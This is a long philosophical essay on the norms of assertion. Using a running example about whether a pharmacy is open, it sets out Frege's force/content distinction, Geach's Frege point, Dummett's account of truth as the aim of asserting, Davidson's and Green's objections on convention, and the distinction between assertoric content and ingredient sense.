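# What an Assertion Claims: Truth, Grounds and the Norms of Assertion

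## What an assertion is and how it can be at fault

An assertion is an act of putting something forward as being so. People make assertions when they tell a stranger the time, report a test result or give evidence in court, usually with a declarative sentence such as "Oranges are citruses". Linguists, logicians and philosophers of language rely on the notion in their theories of meaning, truth and inference, though they disagree a good deal about what asserting is.

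A hearer can object to what a speaker asserts ("That's not true") or to the speaker's entitlement to assert it ("How do you know that?"). A speaker can deserve one complaint without the other, since people with excellent evidence are sometimes mistaken and people who are only guessing are sometimes right. Philosophers of language have long asked how the two faults are related, and answering that question requires care about what a person does in asserting something.

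### Force and content

When a neighbour asks "Is the pharmacy open?" and a woman answers "The pharmacy is open," the woman asserts that the pharmacy is open and the neighbour asserts nothing. Someone who says "If the pharmacy is open, I'll buy plasters on the way home" asserts the conditional but not that the pharmacy is open, since what they said could be true even if the pharmacy is shut. An actor who says "The pharmacy is open" in a play uses the woman's exact words but tells the audience nothing about any pharmacy. All four utterances involve the same content, that the pharmacy is open. They differ in force, which is whatever makes an utterance an assertion and not a question, a guess or a line in a play.

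The distinction owes most to the logician Gottlob Frege. In a fragment of 1897, translated in *Some Frege Passages from Late Fragments on Logic*, Frege distinguished the thought that a sentence expresses (his word for its content, not for anything in a person's head), the judgement by which somebody recognises the thought as true, and the assertion by which they communicate that recognition. The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held much the same view. In a passage that Peter Pagin and Neri Marsili quote in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Assertion*, he says that a proposition stays the same whether people affirm, deny, doubt or ask about it. Ordinary reasoning supports this. From "If the pharmacy is open, I'll buy plasters" and "The pharmacy is open", it follows that the speaker will buy plasters. It would not follow if "the pharmacy is open" had one content after "if" and another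 on its own.

Saying a true declarative sentence is not enough to make an assertion. *Speech Acts*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes someone in a windowless room who tests a microphone by saying "It's raining". If it happens to be raining, that person has said something true but asserted nothing. Adding the word "true" does not turn a sentence into an assertion. Frege remarked that "It is true that 2 is prime" means no more than "2 is prime", and an actor can say either sentence on stage without asserting it.

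Some philosophers now doubt that content and force can be cleanly separated. In *Questions, content and the varieties of force*, Schmitz notes that a person can make an assertion just by answering "yes" to a question. Since "yes" expresses agreement, Schmitz argues, the question must already contain an assertion to agree with, though the questioner has not yet committed anyone to it. Frege took the same fact to show instead that the question and answer share a thought, and that the answer adds the assertion. But even Schmitz distinguishes asserting from what a person asserts, and that distinction is enough here.

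Assertoric force is harder to define. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2017) lists six main answers. Five of them say that to assert is to express a belief, to use a declarative sentence, to add something to what the parties to a conversation take for granted, to take on a commitment, or to do something that falls under a distinctive rule. The sixth denies that the word "assertion" picks out any single interesting kind of act. Commitment is perhaps the easiest of these ideas to recognise from ordinary life. A person who asserts something takes on a responsibility to defend it if challenged, or else to withdraw it. The actor and the microphone tester take on no such responsibility, so it would be silly to ask either of them "How do you know?"

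### Five speakers and a pharmacy

Every content considered here has a truth condition, which is how things must be for the sentence to be true. If someone says "The pharmacy is open" about a certain shop one evening, the truth condition is that the shop is open at that time. This condition does not involve the speaker. Grounds are the evidence or reasons a speaker has for what they assert. An assertion is sincere when the speaker makes it in their own voice and believes it.

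Suppose a man with a prescription stops people in the street on several Sunday evenings and asks whether the pharmacy round the corner is open. They all answer, "The pharmacy is open."

Ada has just come out of the shop, where the pharmacist was serving a queue. Ben has never seen the shop, but he has a hunch that it is open, and it is. Cora read on the door that morning that the shop is open until nine, but the pharmacist has since fallen ill and locked up early. Dan has only a hunch that the shop is open on the same evening as Cora, and he is wrong.

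| | The speaker has good grounds | The speaker has no grounds |
|---|---|---|
| The pharmacy is open | Ada: true, with grounds | Ben: true, by a lucky guess |
| The pharmacy is shut | Cora: false, despite good grounds | Dan: false and groundless |

All four believe what they say, even Ben and Dan, who are guessing. But Ben and Dan assert that it's open rather than saying "I'd guess it's open". Someone who says "I'd guess" lets the hearer know how little there is to go on, and takes on a weaker commitment.

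A fifth speaker, Edith, does not fit in the table. She believes the pharmacy is shut but tells the man it is open, to get rid of him. She is lying. There is no agreed definition of lying, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) sets out the most widely accepted one, on which a person lies by making a statement to someone else that the speaker believes to be false, intending the other person to believe it is true. This definition does not require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner of the Spanish Fascists tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes the man is somewhere else, but the comrade has gone to the cemetery, and they arrest him there. By the standard definition the prisoner lied, although what he said was true. So Edith lies whether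 the pharmacy is open or shut, and Cora, who says something false, does not lie.

Lying is also narrower than misleading. In an example from the same entry, John asks his girlfriend Mary whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been ill with mononucleosis for the past two weeks. That is true, and Mary believes it, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. She has tried to deceive John without lying to him, because she leaves him to infer that she hasn't seen Valentino and does not assert it.

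### Was the speaker right?

If the man with the prescription later asks himself whether the person he stopped was right, he could mean more than one thing. If he means only that the pharmacy was open, Ada and Ben were right, and so was Edith if the shop happened to be open. If he means that the person had a proper basis for saying so, Ada and Cora were right and Ben was not. Only Ada was right in both senses. If he is asking about honesty, only Edith was at fault.

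Whether a speaker deserves blame is a further question. On learning the facts, the person who asked would probably excuse Cora, whose answer sent him to a locked door, and might well be annoyed with Ben, whose answer got him his medicine. The philosopher Keith DeRose distinguishes what a rule requires from what a person has reason to think it requires in the case at hand. If the rule is to assert only what is true, Cora broke it while reasonably believing that she was following it. In DeRose's terms, her assertion was primarily improper but secondarily proper, and she deserves no blame. Ben's assertion was primarily proper because it followed the rule, but secondarily improper because he had no reason to think it did, so he deserves no credit.

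The distinction is useful, but it makes the evidence harder to interpret. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on assertion points out that people's intuitions are not labelled "primary" or "secondary". Two philosophers can agree that Cora did nothing wrong and still disagree about whether this counts against a rule of truth, since one of them may attribute the intuition to her having a good excuse. The word "correctness" therefore needs some caution. An assertion is correct if it meets the standard by which assertions should be judged, and the parties disagree about what that standard is.

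### Rules of chess and rules of the table

An assertion can also go wrong in ways that have little to do with asserting in particular. Ada could answer rudely. If the man intends to rob the pharmacy, Edith may do well to send him to a door she believes is locked. Politeness and morality apply to assertions, but they apply equally to questions, orders and driving. Philosophers who ask for the norm of assertion usually want a standard that applies to assertions simply because they are assertions. Many of them think this standard is a constitutive norm, a rule that makes an act the kind of act it is.

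The term "constitutive" comes from a distinction, made famous by John Searle, between regulative and constitutive rules. García-Carpintero quotes Searle's 1964 illustration in *How to Understand Rule-Constituted Kinds*. Regulative rules govern an activity that exists independently of them, as the rules of polite table behaviour govern eating. Constitutive rules create the possibility of an activity, as the rules of chess do. Without those rules people could still push pieces of wood about a board, but nobody could castle or give check. One game may have both kinds of rule. García-Carpintero takes the rule that a chess player must press the clock with the hand that made the move to be regulative, and the rule that a player may castle only when the king is not in check to be constitutive.

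Applied to assertion, the idea is that some rule of the form "assert something only if..." is to asserting what the rules of chess are to chess. Ada's utterance would be an assertion, and the actor's would not, because only hers is answerable to that rule. The obvious worry is that if the rules create the activity, anybody who breaks them seems to have stopped taking part. No assertion could then break the rule for asserting, and liars and careless talkers would not be asserting at all.

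García-Carpintero replies with examples from real games. The pitcher Gaylord Perry is in the Baseball Hall of Fame, although it is common knowledge that he threw illegal spitballs throughout his career. It would be absurd to conclude that neither he nor his teammates were playing baseball in those games. Under the official laws of chess, a player who commits three violations loses the game, so there must have been a game to lose. On this account, a constitutive rule sets out what players must do, and they can break it and still be playing. This seems the better account of games, and it is the only one of the two that could fit assertion.

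The philosopher J. L. Austin had already drawn this distinction for acts of speech in general. A bystander with no authority who says "I declare this ship the *Noam Chomsky*" has not named a ship. Austin called such failures misfires. Someone who promises to come to lunch with no intention of coming has still made a promise, and Austin called this an abuse. Edith's lie is an abuse. She does assert that the pharmacy is open, which is why the man can hold her to it.

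The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* explains that some philosophers use "constitutive" differently, reserving it for definitions that nobody can violate and calling any rule that a speaker can break regulative. The phrase "norms of assertion" is also ambiguous. Schwarz observes in *Norms of assertion* that it sometimes means a rule that people must obey, or try to obey, to take part in the activity at all, and sometimes a social norm that is normally in force when they do. Tipping in cafés, for example, is a social norm, but it does not constitute any activity. So a finding that people disapprove of groundless assertions would not by itself show that a demand for grounds is part of what asserting is.

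### Two questions

The first question is which standard governs assertion. The main candidates are truth, belief, good grounds and, since Timothy Williamson proposed it in 1996, knowledge. Cora and Ben are the difficult cases. People who are inclined to call Cora's answer entirely proper tend to favour good grounds as the standard, while those who think something was wrong with it, even if she was blameless, tend to favour a standard that includes truth.

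The other question is whether all of that standard, or only part of it, determines what the speaker said. Ada and Ben said the same thing, although Ada had grounds and Ben had none. Suppose that asserting requires grounds and that the whole requirement is part of the content. Then "The pharmacy is open" would mean something like "The pharmacy is open and I have good reason to think so", and Ben would have said something false even though the pharmacy was open. This is hard to believe. It also fits badly with "If the pharmacy is open, I'll buy plasters", where the condition is about the pharmacy and not anyone's evidence.

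A number of philosophers, John Dewey and Michael Dummett among them, hoped to explain truth in terms of the correctness of assertions, which they took to be the more basic notion. Someone who explains truth this way cannot start by assuming that truth alone fixes an assertion's content and that grounds are a separate matter, because that assumption already relies on the notion of truth. They must first find, within the practice of asserting, a way to tell a fault in what a speaker says from a fault in saying it.

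## Truth as the point of asserting: Frege to Dummett, 1879 to 1973

### Frege's sign

Frege needed a sign for assertion because he was inventing a written language for proofs. In the *Begriffsschrift* of 1879, the book that founded modern formal logic, some formulas stand alone as established results and others occur only as parts of longer formulas, and a reader has to be able to tell them apart. "If 2 + 2 = 5, then 4 = 5" contains "2 + 2 = 5", but a mathematician who writes the whole sentence does not claim that 2 + 2 = 5. So Frege put a mark, ⊢, in front of whatever he was asserting. The mark shows the force of the assertion, and what follows it gives the content.

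Ordinary language has no sign that marks a sentence as asserted. The logician P. T. Geach, in *Assertion* (1965), points out that when a sentence in non-fiction stands by itself between full stops, the writer probably means to assert it. But the reader's only clue is that the sentence isn't part of a longer one, and putting "if" in front removes that clue. Someone who misses the "if" may well take the rest for an assertion.

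Geach allows a few exceptions. Suppose someone says of the man with the prescription, "If he is under the illusion that the pharmacy is open, he'll have a wasted walk." The speaker has asserted that the pharmacy is not open, even though the words come after "if". Geach calls such assertions "double-barreled", because the speaker makes two assertions with one sentence. He does not count "know" among the exceptions. Someone who said in 1916, "If Russell knows that Wittgenstein is dead, then Wittgenstein is dead," would not have been asserting that Wittgenstein was dead. "Under the illusion that" could not serve as a general sign of assertion, since it adds content about what somebody thinks.

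### Why "it is true that" will not do

A more promising candidate is "it is true that", since people want their assertions to be true, or at least want others to take them for true. Frege came close to this idea in 1879. He imagined a language in which people would say "The violent death of Archimedes at the capture of Syracuse is a fact" instead of "Archimedes perished at the capture of Syracuse". "Is a fact" would be the language's only predicate, and Frege explained his mark as a predicate of this kind, common to all assertions. Geach regards this as a slip that Frege later corrected.

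An argument shows what is wrong with it. Modus ponens is the rule that allows a person to infer "q" from "if p, then q" together with "p". Here is an instance:

1. If it is true that the pharmacy is open, the man can collect his medicine.
2. It is true that the pharmacy is open.
3. So the man can collect his medicine.

Suppose that "it is true that" carried assertoric force wherever it occurred. Anybody who put forward line 1 would then have asserted that the pharmacy is open, but people say such things when they have no idea whether it is. Suppose instead that the phrase carried force in line 2 and none in line 1, as part of its meaning. It would then mean different things in the two lines, and the argument would trade on an ambiguity. Yet the argument is plainly valid. So the phrase must mean the same in both places, and the force of line 2 has to come from somewhere else. Frege's mark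 shows where:

⊢ If p, then q.
⊢ p.
Therefore ⊢ q.

The letter "p" has the same content in the first and second lines, though the speaker asserts it only in the second. Geach calls this "the Frege point". It also applies on the stage, where adding "It is true that" to the line "The pharmacy is open" does not make the actor's words an assertion.

Frege had a further reason for thinking that calling a thought true is not the same as judging that it is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he held that a person who goes from the thought that p to the thought that p is true has only moved to another thought. They could entertain either thought without accepting it, and adding "true" again would not change that. He believed that every true sentence refers to an object, which he called the True, and that judging is instead an advance from the thought to that object. Few philosophers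 have accepted this account of judging.

Geach used the Frege point against several of his contemporaries. P. F. Strawson had suggested that someone who says "That's true" is endorsing an earlier statement, not making a new one. But someone who says "If what the policeman said is true, we should leave" endorses nothing. Geach gave the same reply to philosophers who thought that to call an act bad is to condemn it, not to describe it. A father may reason, "If doing something is bad, making your little brother do it is also bad. Tormenting the cat is bad. So making your little brother torment the cat is bad." He condemns nothing in the first premise, yet the conclusion follows only if "bad" means the same throughout.

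Geach also argued that the parts of a sentence can be true or false when nobody is asserting them. Someone who asserts "Either the pharmacy is open or the pharmacist is ill" asserts neither half, but what they say is true exactly when at least one half is true. Some philosophers at Oxford held that a sentence is true or false only when somebody uses it to make a statement. Geach thought this view made it impossible to explain how "or" works, and he seems to be right. His point also looks awkward for anyone who hopes to explain truth by what people do when they assert things.

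### Playing to win

Michael Dummett had already tried to connect truth with asserting in his 1959 paper *Truth*. He thought Frege had kept the two too far apart. On Frege's theory, a sentence refers to one of two objects, the True or the False, and someone who knows the conditions under which it refers to the True knows its sense. Frege brings in what people do with sentences only after he has explained sense and reference.

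Dummett compared truth with winning a game. A description of chess might give the starting position and the permitted moves, and then sort the final positions into wins for White, wins for Black and draws. If "win" and "draw" were mere labels, a reader could learn all of this without finding out that each player tries to win. A different game, in which both players tried to get themselves checkmated, could have the same moves and the same list of final positions. To understand winning, a person has to know that players aim to win. Dummett thought that, in the same way, it is part of the concept of truth that speakers aim at making true statements. Even a complete list of the circumstances in which each sentence is true leaves that out.

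A table could list, for every sentence of a language, the circumstances that put it in column A and those that put it in column B, but nothing in the table would show that column A is truth. People might say "The pharmacy is open" to tell each other that it is shut, and use every other sentence in the same reversed way. If Frege's theory settled the senses of sentences before anybody asserted anything, these people would be expressing the same thoughts as English speakers and denying them. Dummett rejected this description, since their sentence "The pharmacy is open" would surely mean that the pharmacy is shut. He concluded that Frege had brought in assertion too late, because sentences do not have their senses before people use them to assert things.

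Dummett's argument is compatible with Geach's, because Geach's concerns particular occurrences of a sentence and Dummett's concerns what gives sentences their content. A clause after "if" can be true without anybody asserting it, even if there would be no truth or falsity without a practice of asserting. Similarly, a chess position can be won for White even if no game has ever reached it, but no position would count as won if there were no such thing as playing to win.

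Dummett also drew from the comparison a test for whether an assertion is true or false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an assertion is false on this test if some state of affairs obtains that the speaker meant to exclude, and true if none does. Frege held that a speaker who asserts "Kepler died in misery" presupposes, but does not assert, that the name "Kepler" stands for somebody. On his view, the sentence would be neither true nor false if Kepler had never existed. By Dummett's test the assertion would be false in that case, since the speaker presumably means to exclude the possibility that Kepler never existed.

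### A convention of speaking truly

Speakers sometimes lie, just as players sometimes lose on purpose. When Edith tells the man that the pharmacy is open but believes it is shut, she makes an assertion without wanting to say something true. So speaking truly cannot be every speaker's aim on every occasion. Dummett took up the problem in *Frege: Philosophy of Language*, which came out in 1973 after a delay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Michael Dummett (1925—2011)* recounts that he and his wife had devoted much of their time from 1965 to 1968 to fighting racism.

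On Dummett's definition, a person asserts something if they say it in a way that deliberately conveys an overriding intention to say something true. Edith meets this condition, because her lie would be useless if she did not seem to be answering the question. But a speaker who knows that the hearer will take them for a liar whatever they say is unlikely to be trying to convey this intention, and they can still assert that the pharmacy is open.

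Dummett also held that assertion rests on a convention, roughly that people should utter declarative sentences in ordinary circumstances only when the sentences are true. Someone who speaks in those circumstances counts as presenting themselves as meaning to speak truly, whether or not they expect to be believed. Edith exploits this convention, which still applies to the unbelieved speaker.

This convention does not require grounds, so if the pharmacy is open, Ben conforms to it with his lucky guess just as Ada does with her good evidence. But a person who seriously tries to say only what is true will want evidence, because without it they are likely to fail. Hearers can therefore blame Ben for not taking enough care, even though he was right. On this view, truth is the standard for assertions, and people need grounds as a way of meeting it.

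Aiming at truth does not by itself distinguish asserting from guessing. Someone who says "I'd guess it's open" also hopes to be right, as does a mathematician who offers a conjecture. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this objection to Dummett's definition and suggests that a stricter requirement, to say only what is true, would do better. Guesses are allowed to be wrong in some sense in which assertions are not, though that sense is hard to define exactly. Later philosophers proposed truth as the constitutive norm of assertion.

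### Davidson's objection

The American philosopher Donald Davidson doubted that any convention could make an utterance an assertion. His essay *Communication and Convention* begins with a contrast much like the one Searle draws between chess and table manners. An explanation of card games has to describe their rules, but an explanation of eating does not. Davidson asks whether speech is more like card games or eating.

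Davidson objects that no conventional sign could guarantee that speakers mean what they say, because people who did not mean it would use the sign too. He imagines an actor in a scene about a fire, who shouts "Fire!" and adds, as the script requires, "I mean it! Look at the smoke!" Then a real fire breaks out in the theatre. The actor shouts the same words to warn the audience, but they sit and watch. Davidson's point is that Frege's assertion sign would not help the actor, because the playwright would already have put it in the script.

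Davidson is right that there can be no such guarantee, but Dummett may not have needed one. Mitchell Green, in *Assertion and Convention*, distinguishes two ways of reading Dummett. On the stronger reading, a person asserts something just by deliberately uttering a sentence with that content. Sarcasm refutes this. If your companion spills lighter fluid over the last of the food and you say "That was brilliant," you have not asserted that it was brilliant. On the weaker reading, the hearers must also recognise that the speaker is invoking the convention. Dummett's wording favours this reading, since he says that hearers recognise the use of the sentence "by its form and context". Theatre audiences know from the context that the convention is suspended, so Davidson's example does not refute the weaker reading.

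Liars do make assertions, so a sign of assertion that liars could use would fail only as a sign of sincerity. The problem for such a sign is actors and jokers, who show that no form of words settles whether the convention is in force. Similarly, two actors can make legal chess moves without playing a game, but no one infers from this that the rules of chess have nothing to do with playing it.

Some defenders of convention have gone further than they need to. Green reports an example from Kölbel in which a man tells a colleague over lunch that their stingy boss will now hand out lunch packs, keep everyone in the office and dock the cost from their pay. The joke works best if the colleague believes it for a moment. Kölbel concludes that the man did make an assertion, though one that in the end counts as a prank and not as an attempt to deceive. Green objects that this is no longer the ordinary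 concept of assertion. That seems fair, since most people would say the man was only joking.

People can also make assertions without using a sentence, which is a more serious difficulty for Dummett's view. In one of Green's examples, the police want a witness to identify a criminal secretly. They gather the suspects in an office on a pretext, and the witness writes "Mr. Pink" on a slip of paper and passes it to an officer. The witness has told the police that Mr. Pink did it, and has lied if the witness believes it was someone else. A defender of convention, such as Robert Stainton, can reply that people learned to assert things with fragments only because they already had declarative sentences for the purpose. Green answers by imagining a language that consists entirely of phrases. When a horse escapes, a speaker who saw it run into the woods could still lie by saying "Behind the barn".

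Green takes a convention to be a practice that could have been otherwise. Shaking hands is a convention because another greeting would have served as well. Speaking truly doesn't seem to be like this. People who want reliable information from one another can't replace believing what they are told with disbelieving it or, in Green's example, scratching their left earlobes. So Dummett was probably wrong to rest assertion on a convention in this sense, but his claim that asserting has truth as its point doesn't depend on one. The witness's slip of paper is right if Mr. Pink did it and wrong if he didn't, even if no convention covers such slips.

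People must also know what it is for a sentence to be true before they can follow the 1973 convention of uttering sentences only when they are true, so they cannot get the notion of truth from the convention. Dummett recognised this problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Assertion*, he asked in the same book how speakers could acquire a concept of truth at all if the first thing they learn is when an assertion is correct.

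## Faults in what is said and faults in saying it: Dummett, 1976 to 1991

Dummett returned to this question in a 1976 paper, "What Is a Theory of Meaning? (II)", and in the William James Lectures, which he gave at Harvard that year. He published a revised version of the lectures only in 1991, as *The Logical Basis of Metaphysics*. Hinzen (1997), in *Ways from Meaning to Metaphysics*, calls it an extremely difficult book.

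Dummett starts from the fact that people judge one another's assertions. A hearer accepts or rejects what a speaker asserts, and sometimes the speaker has to withdraw the assertion or the hearer has to admit that the speaker was right. Anybody who can take part in this has some notion of a correct assertion, and Dummett thinks the notion of truth grows out of it. In the most basic sense of "true", a sentence is true just in case an assertion of it would be correct.

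At this stage, though, "correct" covers more than truth. Ben had only a hunch when he told the man with the prescription that the pharmacy was open. He broke a convention of the language by asserting it, so his assertion was incorrect in this broad sense even though the pharmacy was open. A remark can also mislead because there was no reason to make it. Suppose someone says "The pharmacist is sober this evening" about a pharmacist who never drinks. The remark is true and the speaker has excellent grounds for it, but the hearers will suppose that something prompted it. So an assertion may be false though well grounded, like Cora's, groundless though true, like Ben's, or pointless though true and well grounded, like the remark about the pharmacist.

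Dummett accepts that these are three different faults and asks what leads people to separate them. He imagines a community whose language is as rich as ours except that it has no words for commenting on what people say, such as "true", "grounds" or "point". When one of them says "The pharmacy is open", the others gather that the pharmacy is open, that the speaker thinks they have grounds for saying so, and that the speaker thinks it worth saying. They understand the remark without distinguishing these three things. English speakers, once they start to reflect, include only the first in the content of the assertion. Dummett complains that philosophers who equate the meaning of a sentence with its truth condition, and stop there, never ask why the content excludes the other two.

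### A test for sorting complaints

One way to sort the faults is to ask whether a hearer's criticism of an assertion would be cancelled if the hearer learned that things were as the speaker stated. If so, it was a criticism of what the speaker said; if it would survive, it was a criticism of the speaker's saying it. This cancellation test is a reconstruction, not Dummett's own wording, but it draws the line where he thinks people draw it.

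Suppose the man finds a locked door, comes back and tells Cora that she was wrong. If he then learned that he had tried the shop next to the pharmacy, and that the pharmacy had been open all along, he would have to withdraw his complaint. His complaint against Ben is that Ben had no business sending people to a shop he had never seen, and that complaint stands even if the shop was open. Dan deserves both complaints, and learning that the shop was open would remove only the first. Edith's lie is a fault in the saying, since she was dishonest whether or not the shop was open. So is the remark about the sober pharmacist, because confirming that he was sober gives nobody a reason for having mentioned it. The test separates falsity from the other faults, but it does not separate groundlessness, dishonesty and pointlessness from one another.

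The test may be circular as an explanation of truth, because it relies on the idea of things being as the speaker stated, which looks very much like a definition of truth. Rumfitt (2019), in *Truth*, defends an account that he takes from Strawson, on which a person makes a true statement if and only if things are as that person states them to be. On that account, anybody who understands the test already has the notion that it was supposed to supply.

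Hearers can avoid this problem by taking one assertion at a time. To test the complaint against Ben, the man can ask, without using any word for truth, whether it would still stand if he learned that the pharmacy was open. Dummett's imaginary community could do the same. The problem returns when somebody tries to state the test for all assertions at once. Even then, the word "true" may not be needed. Rumfitt discusses a suggestion by the logician Arthur Prior that words like "somehow" and "however" already let English speakers generalise in the right way, as in "She says that things are somehow, and they are thus." But Rumfitt doubts that such formulas would teach the notion of truth to someone who had no grasp of it. To understand what it is for an utterance to say that the pharmacy is open, a person plausibly has to know that the utterance is true if and only if the pharmacy is open.

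A worse difficulty is that the hearer must already know what the speaker stated in order to run the test. Suppose a philosopher counts the speaker's having good reason as part of what "The pharmacy is open" means. Learning that things were as Ben stated would then include learning that Ben had good reason. That would cancel the complaint against him, and groundlessness would count as a fault in what he said. The test therefore cannot show that grounds lie outside the content, because its result depends on what the hearer already takes the content to be.

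The Research Group in Analytic Philosophy's *Falsity and retraction* (2015) quotes a passage in which Dummett says that when an assertion proves incorrect there is a definite consequence, "namely that the speaker must withdraw it". Anyone can observe withdrawals without having a notion of truth, but speakers withdraw groundless assertions as well as false ones. If the man asks Ben how he knows, and Ben admits that he has never seen the shop, Ben will have to retreat to "Well, I'd guess it's open". Once the man has his medicine, nobody will make Ben take anything back, and this is a real difference between the two faults. It still leaves open why people who started with a single broad notion of correctness should attach any importance to that difference.

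### What comes after "if"

Dummett finds the main reason in longer sentences. His chief example is "I shall be in New York next week". Hearers who take this in usually have some idea of the speaker's grounds. She may be announcing a plan, or she may be predicting where other people's decisions will put her, and Dummett feels a strong temptation to say that the sentence has a different sense in each case. So it is a sentence whose grounds one might well be inclined to count as part of its content. The argument against doing so goes like this:

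1. Suppose "I shall be in New York next week" is true only if the speaker now has grounds for it, such as an intention to go or evidence that she will.
2. The clause after "if" in a conditional states the condition that the sentence in that clause is true.
3. Then "If I am in New York next week, I shall meet my friends" must mean that she will meet them if she now intends to be there, or if it now looks as though she will be.
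4. It does not mean that.

(English puts the clause after "if" into the present tense, but it still concerns next week.)

Two cases support the fourth step. Suppose that when the woman speaks, she neither intends to travel nor has any reason to expect that she will. On Tuesday her firm unexpectedly sends her to New York, and she spends the week there without seeing her friends. What she said has turned out wrong. Now suppose that she does intend to go, but a strike keeps her at home and she sees nobody. Nobody would tell her that she had been wrong. In both cases it matters whether she is in New York, but not what her state of mind was when she spoke.

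Dummett allows that the conditional as a whole may express the speaker's intention to meet her friends if she gets there. Her grounds still matter to whether she ought to have said it, but they are not part of what the clause after "if" means.

The same problem arises with "or". Suppose the firm has told the woman that it will send her to its New York or Chicago office next week, but has not decided which. She has excellent grounds for saying "I shall be in either New York or Chicago next week", but none for asserting either half by itself. If each half were true only when she had grounds for it, neither would be true, yet she could still properly assert the whole sentence. We would then have to give up the simple account of "or", on which such a sentence is true exactly when at least one half is. "Not" causes similar trouble, because a person who has no grounds for thinking that the pharmacy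 is open may also have none for thinking that it is not open.

*Dummett speaks* (2010), a blog post that collects passages from Dummett's 1973 book, states the general lesson. The truth conditions of a sentence help to determine the truth conditions of longer sentences that contain it, but the conditions for properly asserting it do not determine when one may properly assert the longer ones. For example, the woman may properly assert the "or" sentence but neither half of it.

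Mathematics is different for intuitionists, the mathematicians and philosophers who hold that a mathematical statement is true only if there is a proof of it. On their account, "A or B" is true when there is a proof of A or a proof of B, and "if A, then B" supposes that there is a proof of A. Truth and the best possible grounds therefore coincide in these compound sentences as well as in simple ones. Dummett had great sympathy with intuitionism. He thinks truth and grounds differ in talk about next week because of how we use "if" and "or" there, not because they must differ in every kind of talk.

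The argument also supplies what the cancellation test was missing. A speaker's grounds are not part of the content of the clause after "if", and by the Frege point a sentence has the same content there as it has by itself. So Ben's assertion was about the shop, not his evidence, and we can now use the test to sort the complaints. A philosopher could still hold that grounds belong to the content of free-standing sentences only, but would then have to explain why modus ponens is valid.

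### Assertoric content and ingredient sense

Dummett distinguishes a sentence's assertoric content from its ingredient sense. Someone knows the assertoric content if, given any description of a possible situation detailed enough to settle the matter, they can tell whether asserting the sentence would be correct in that situation. They may still not know how the sentence affects the assertoric content of longer sentences that contain it. For that, they would need to know its ingredient sense.

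Two statements can be assertible in the same circumstances but contribute differently to a conditional. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with "It will rain tomorrow" and the statement that one may correctly assert that it will rain tomorrow. Anyone in a position to assert one is in a position to assert the other. But "If it will rain tomorrow, the match will be cancelled" does not mean that the match will be cancelled if anyone is entitled today to predict rain. Even the best forecast may be wrong, and the organisers will go by the actual weather. The Encyclopedia notes that the future tense suits the example because better evidence than anyone can have now will normally turn up later.

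*Dummett speaks* compares the distinction with one the philosopher David Lewis drew between two roles of a sentence's meaning. The meaning determines whether a person who utters the sentence in given circumstances speaks truly, and it helps determine the meanings of longer sentences. "I am speaking" resembles "2 + 2 = 4" in that anyone who says it aloud is right. But "Necessarily, 2 + 2 = 4" is true, while "Necessarily, I am speaking" is false, since the speaker could have kept quiet.

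Dummett's own account of the distinction in 1991 begins with a three-valued logic. The Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz gave sentences the values 1, ½ and 0, and an assertion is correct only if the sentence has the value 1. If Kepler never existed, one might give "Kepler died in misery" the value ½, because its negation would be no better to assert. A second sentence, "It is the case that Kepler died in misery", is stipulated to have the value 1 when the first does and 0 otherwise. The two sentences are correct to assert in exactly the same circumstances, so they share their assertoric content. But in Łukasiewicz's system a conditional gets 1 when its second part has at least as high a value as its first, and ½ when the first part has ½ and the second has 0. So if Kepler never existed, "If Kepler died in misery, the Moon is made of cheese" gets ½, while the same sentence with "it is the case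 that" after "if" gets 1, and a person could correctly assert only the second conditional.

This helps with a puzzle from the last section, where Dummett counted the assertion about Kepler as false and Frege held that it was neither true nor false. Dummett now says that such an assertion can be incorrect in two ways, which people need to tell apart only to explain how "not" and perhaps other logical words work. A speaker who asserts the sentence on its own is equally wrong either way. Dummett concedes that English speakers have no exact practice for longer sentences containing empty names, so the example shows what a language could be like more than what English is like.

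He also uses the distinction against Saul Kripke. Suppose people introduce the name "St. Joachim" for the father of the Virgin Mary, whoever he was. Kripke holds that "St. Joachim might not have had a daughter" is true and "The father of Mary might not have had a daughter" is not. He infers that the two sentences without "might" express different propositions. Dummett replies that these shorter sentences have the same assertoric content and differ only in ingredient sense. Speakers of a language that couldn't express how things might have been would notice no difference between them.

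Dummett later illustrated the distinction with "It is raining here" and "It is raining where I am". If a friend says either of these on the telephone, the hearer learns the same thing. But "It is always raining here" means that it always rains in that place, while "It is always raining where I am" means that it rains wherever the friend goes. Tsohatzidis, in *The Distance Between “Here” and “Where I Am”*, argues that the sentences are not equivalent even without "always". Someone in a New York office can point to Cairo on a map and say "It is raining here" to report rain in Cairo, but "It is raining where I am" would report rain in New York. A car park attendant who goes indoors to ask the boss for an umbrella can say "It is raining where I am", meaning at his post, but not "It is raining here". And a patient can point to three parts of the body and say "I have pain here, here, and here",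 but replacing each "here" with "where I am" produces nonsense.

Dummett could insist that "where I am" should be read as "where, at this very moment, I am". Tsohatzidis answers that the two sentences might then match when they stand alone, but they would also match when "always" is added, so the contrast would disappear.

Another of Dummett's pairs is closer to the New York sentences. He claimed that "I shall give you a D" and "I intend to give you a D" have the same assertoric content, though "If I give you a D, you will forfeit your grant" plainly differs from a conditional about what the teacher intends. Tsohatzidis again finds that the short sentences differ. A teacher who does not intend to give the D, but knows that others will force them to, can conclude "So, I shall give you a D" but not "So, I intend to". A teacher can also say "I intend to give you a D" and add that death will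 unfortunately come first, but that addition makes no sense after "I shall give you a D". In Tsohatzidis's view, the sentences look alike because people treat statements about what they will do as evidence of what they intend, and vice versa.

These criticisms seem right about the examples, but they do little to weaken the New York argument, which needs only the premise that the clause after "if" is not about the speaker's intentions or evidence. If "I shall give you a D" is not about the teacher's intentions even when it stands alone, that further supports keeping grounds out of the content. The criticisms do weaken Dummett's account of where the distinction comes from. If speakers can tell the two short sentences apart by what it makes sense to say next, they may not have needed conditionals to learn the difference.

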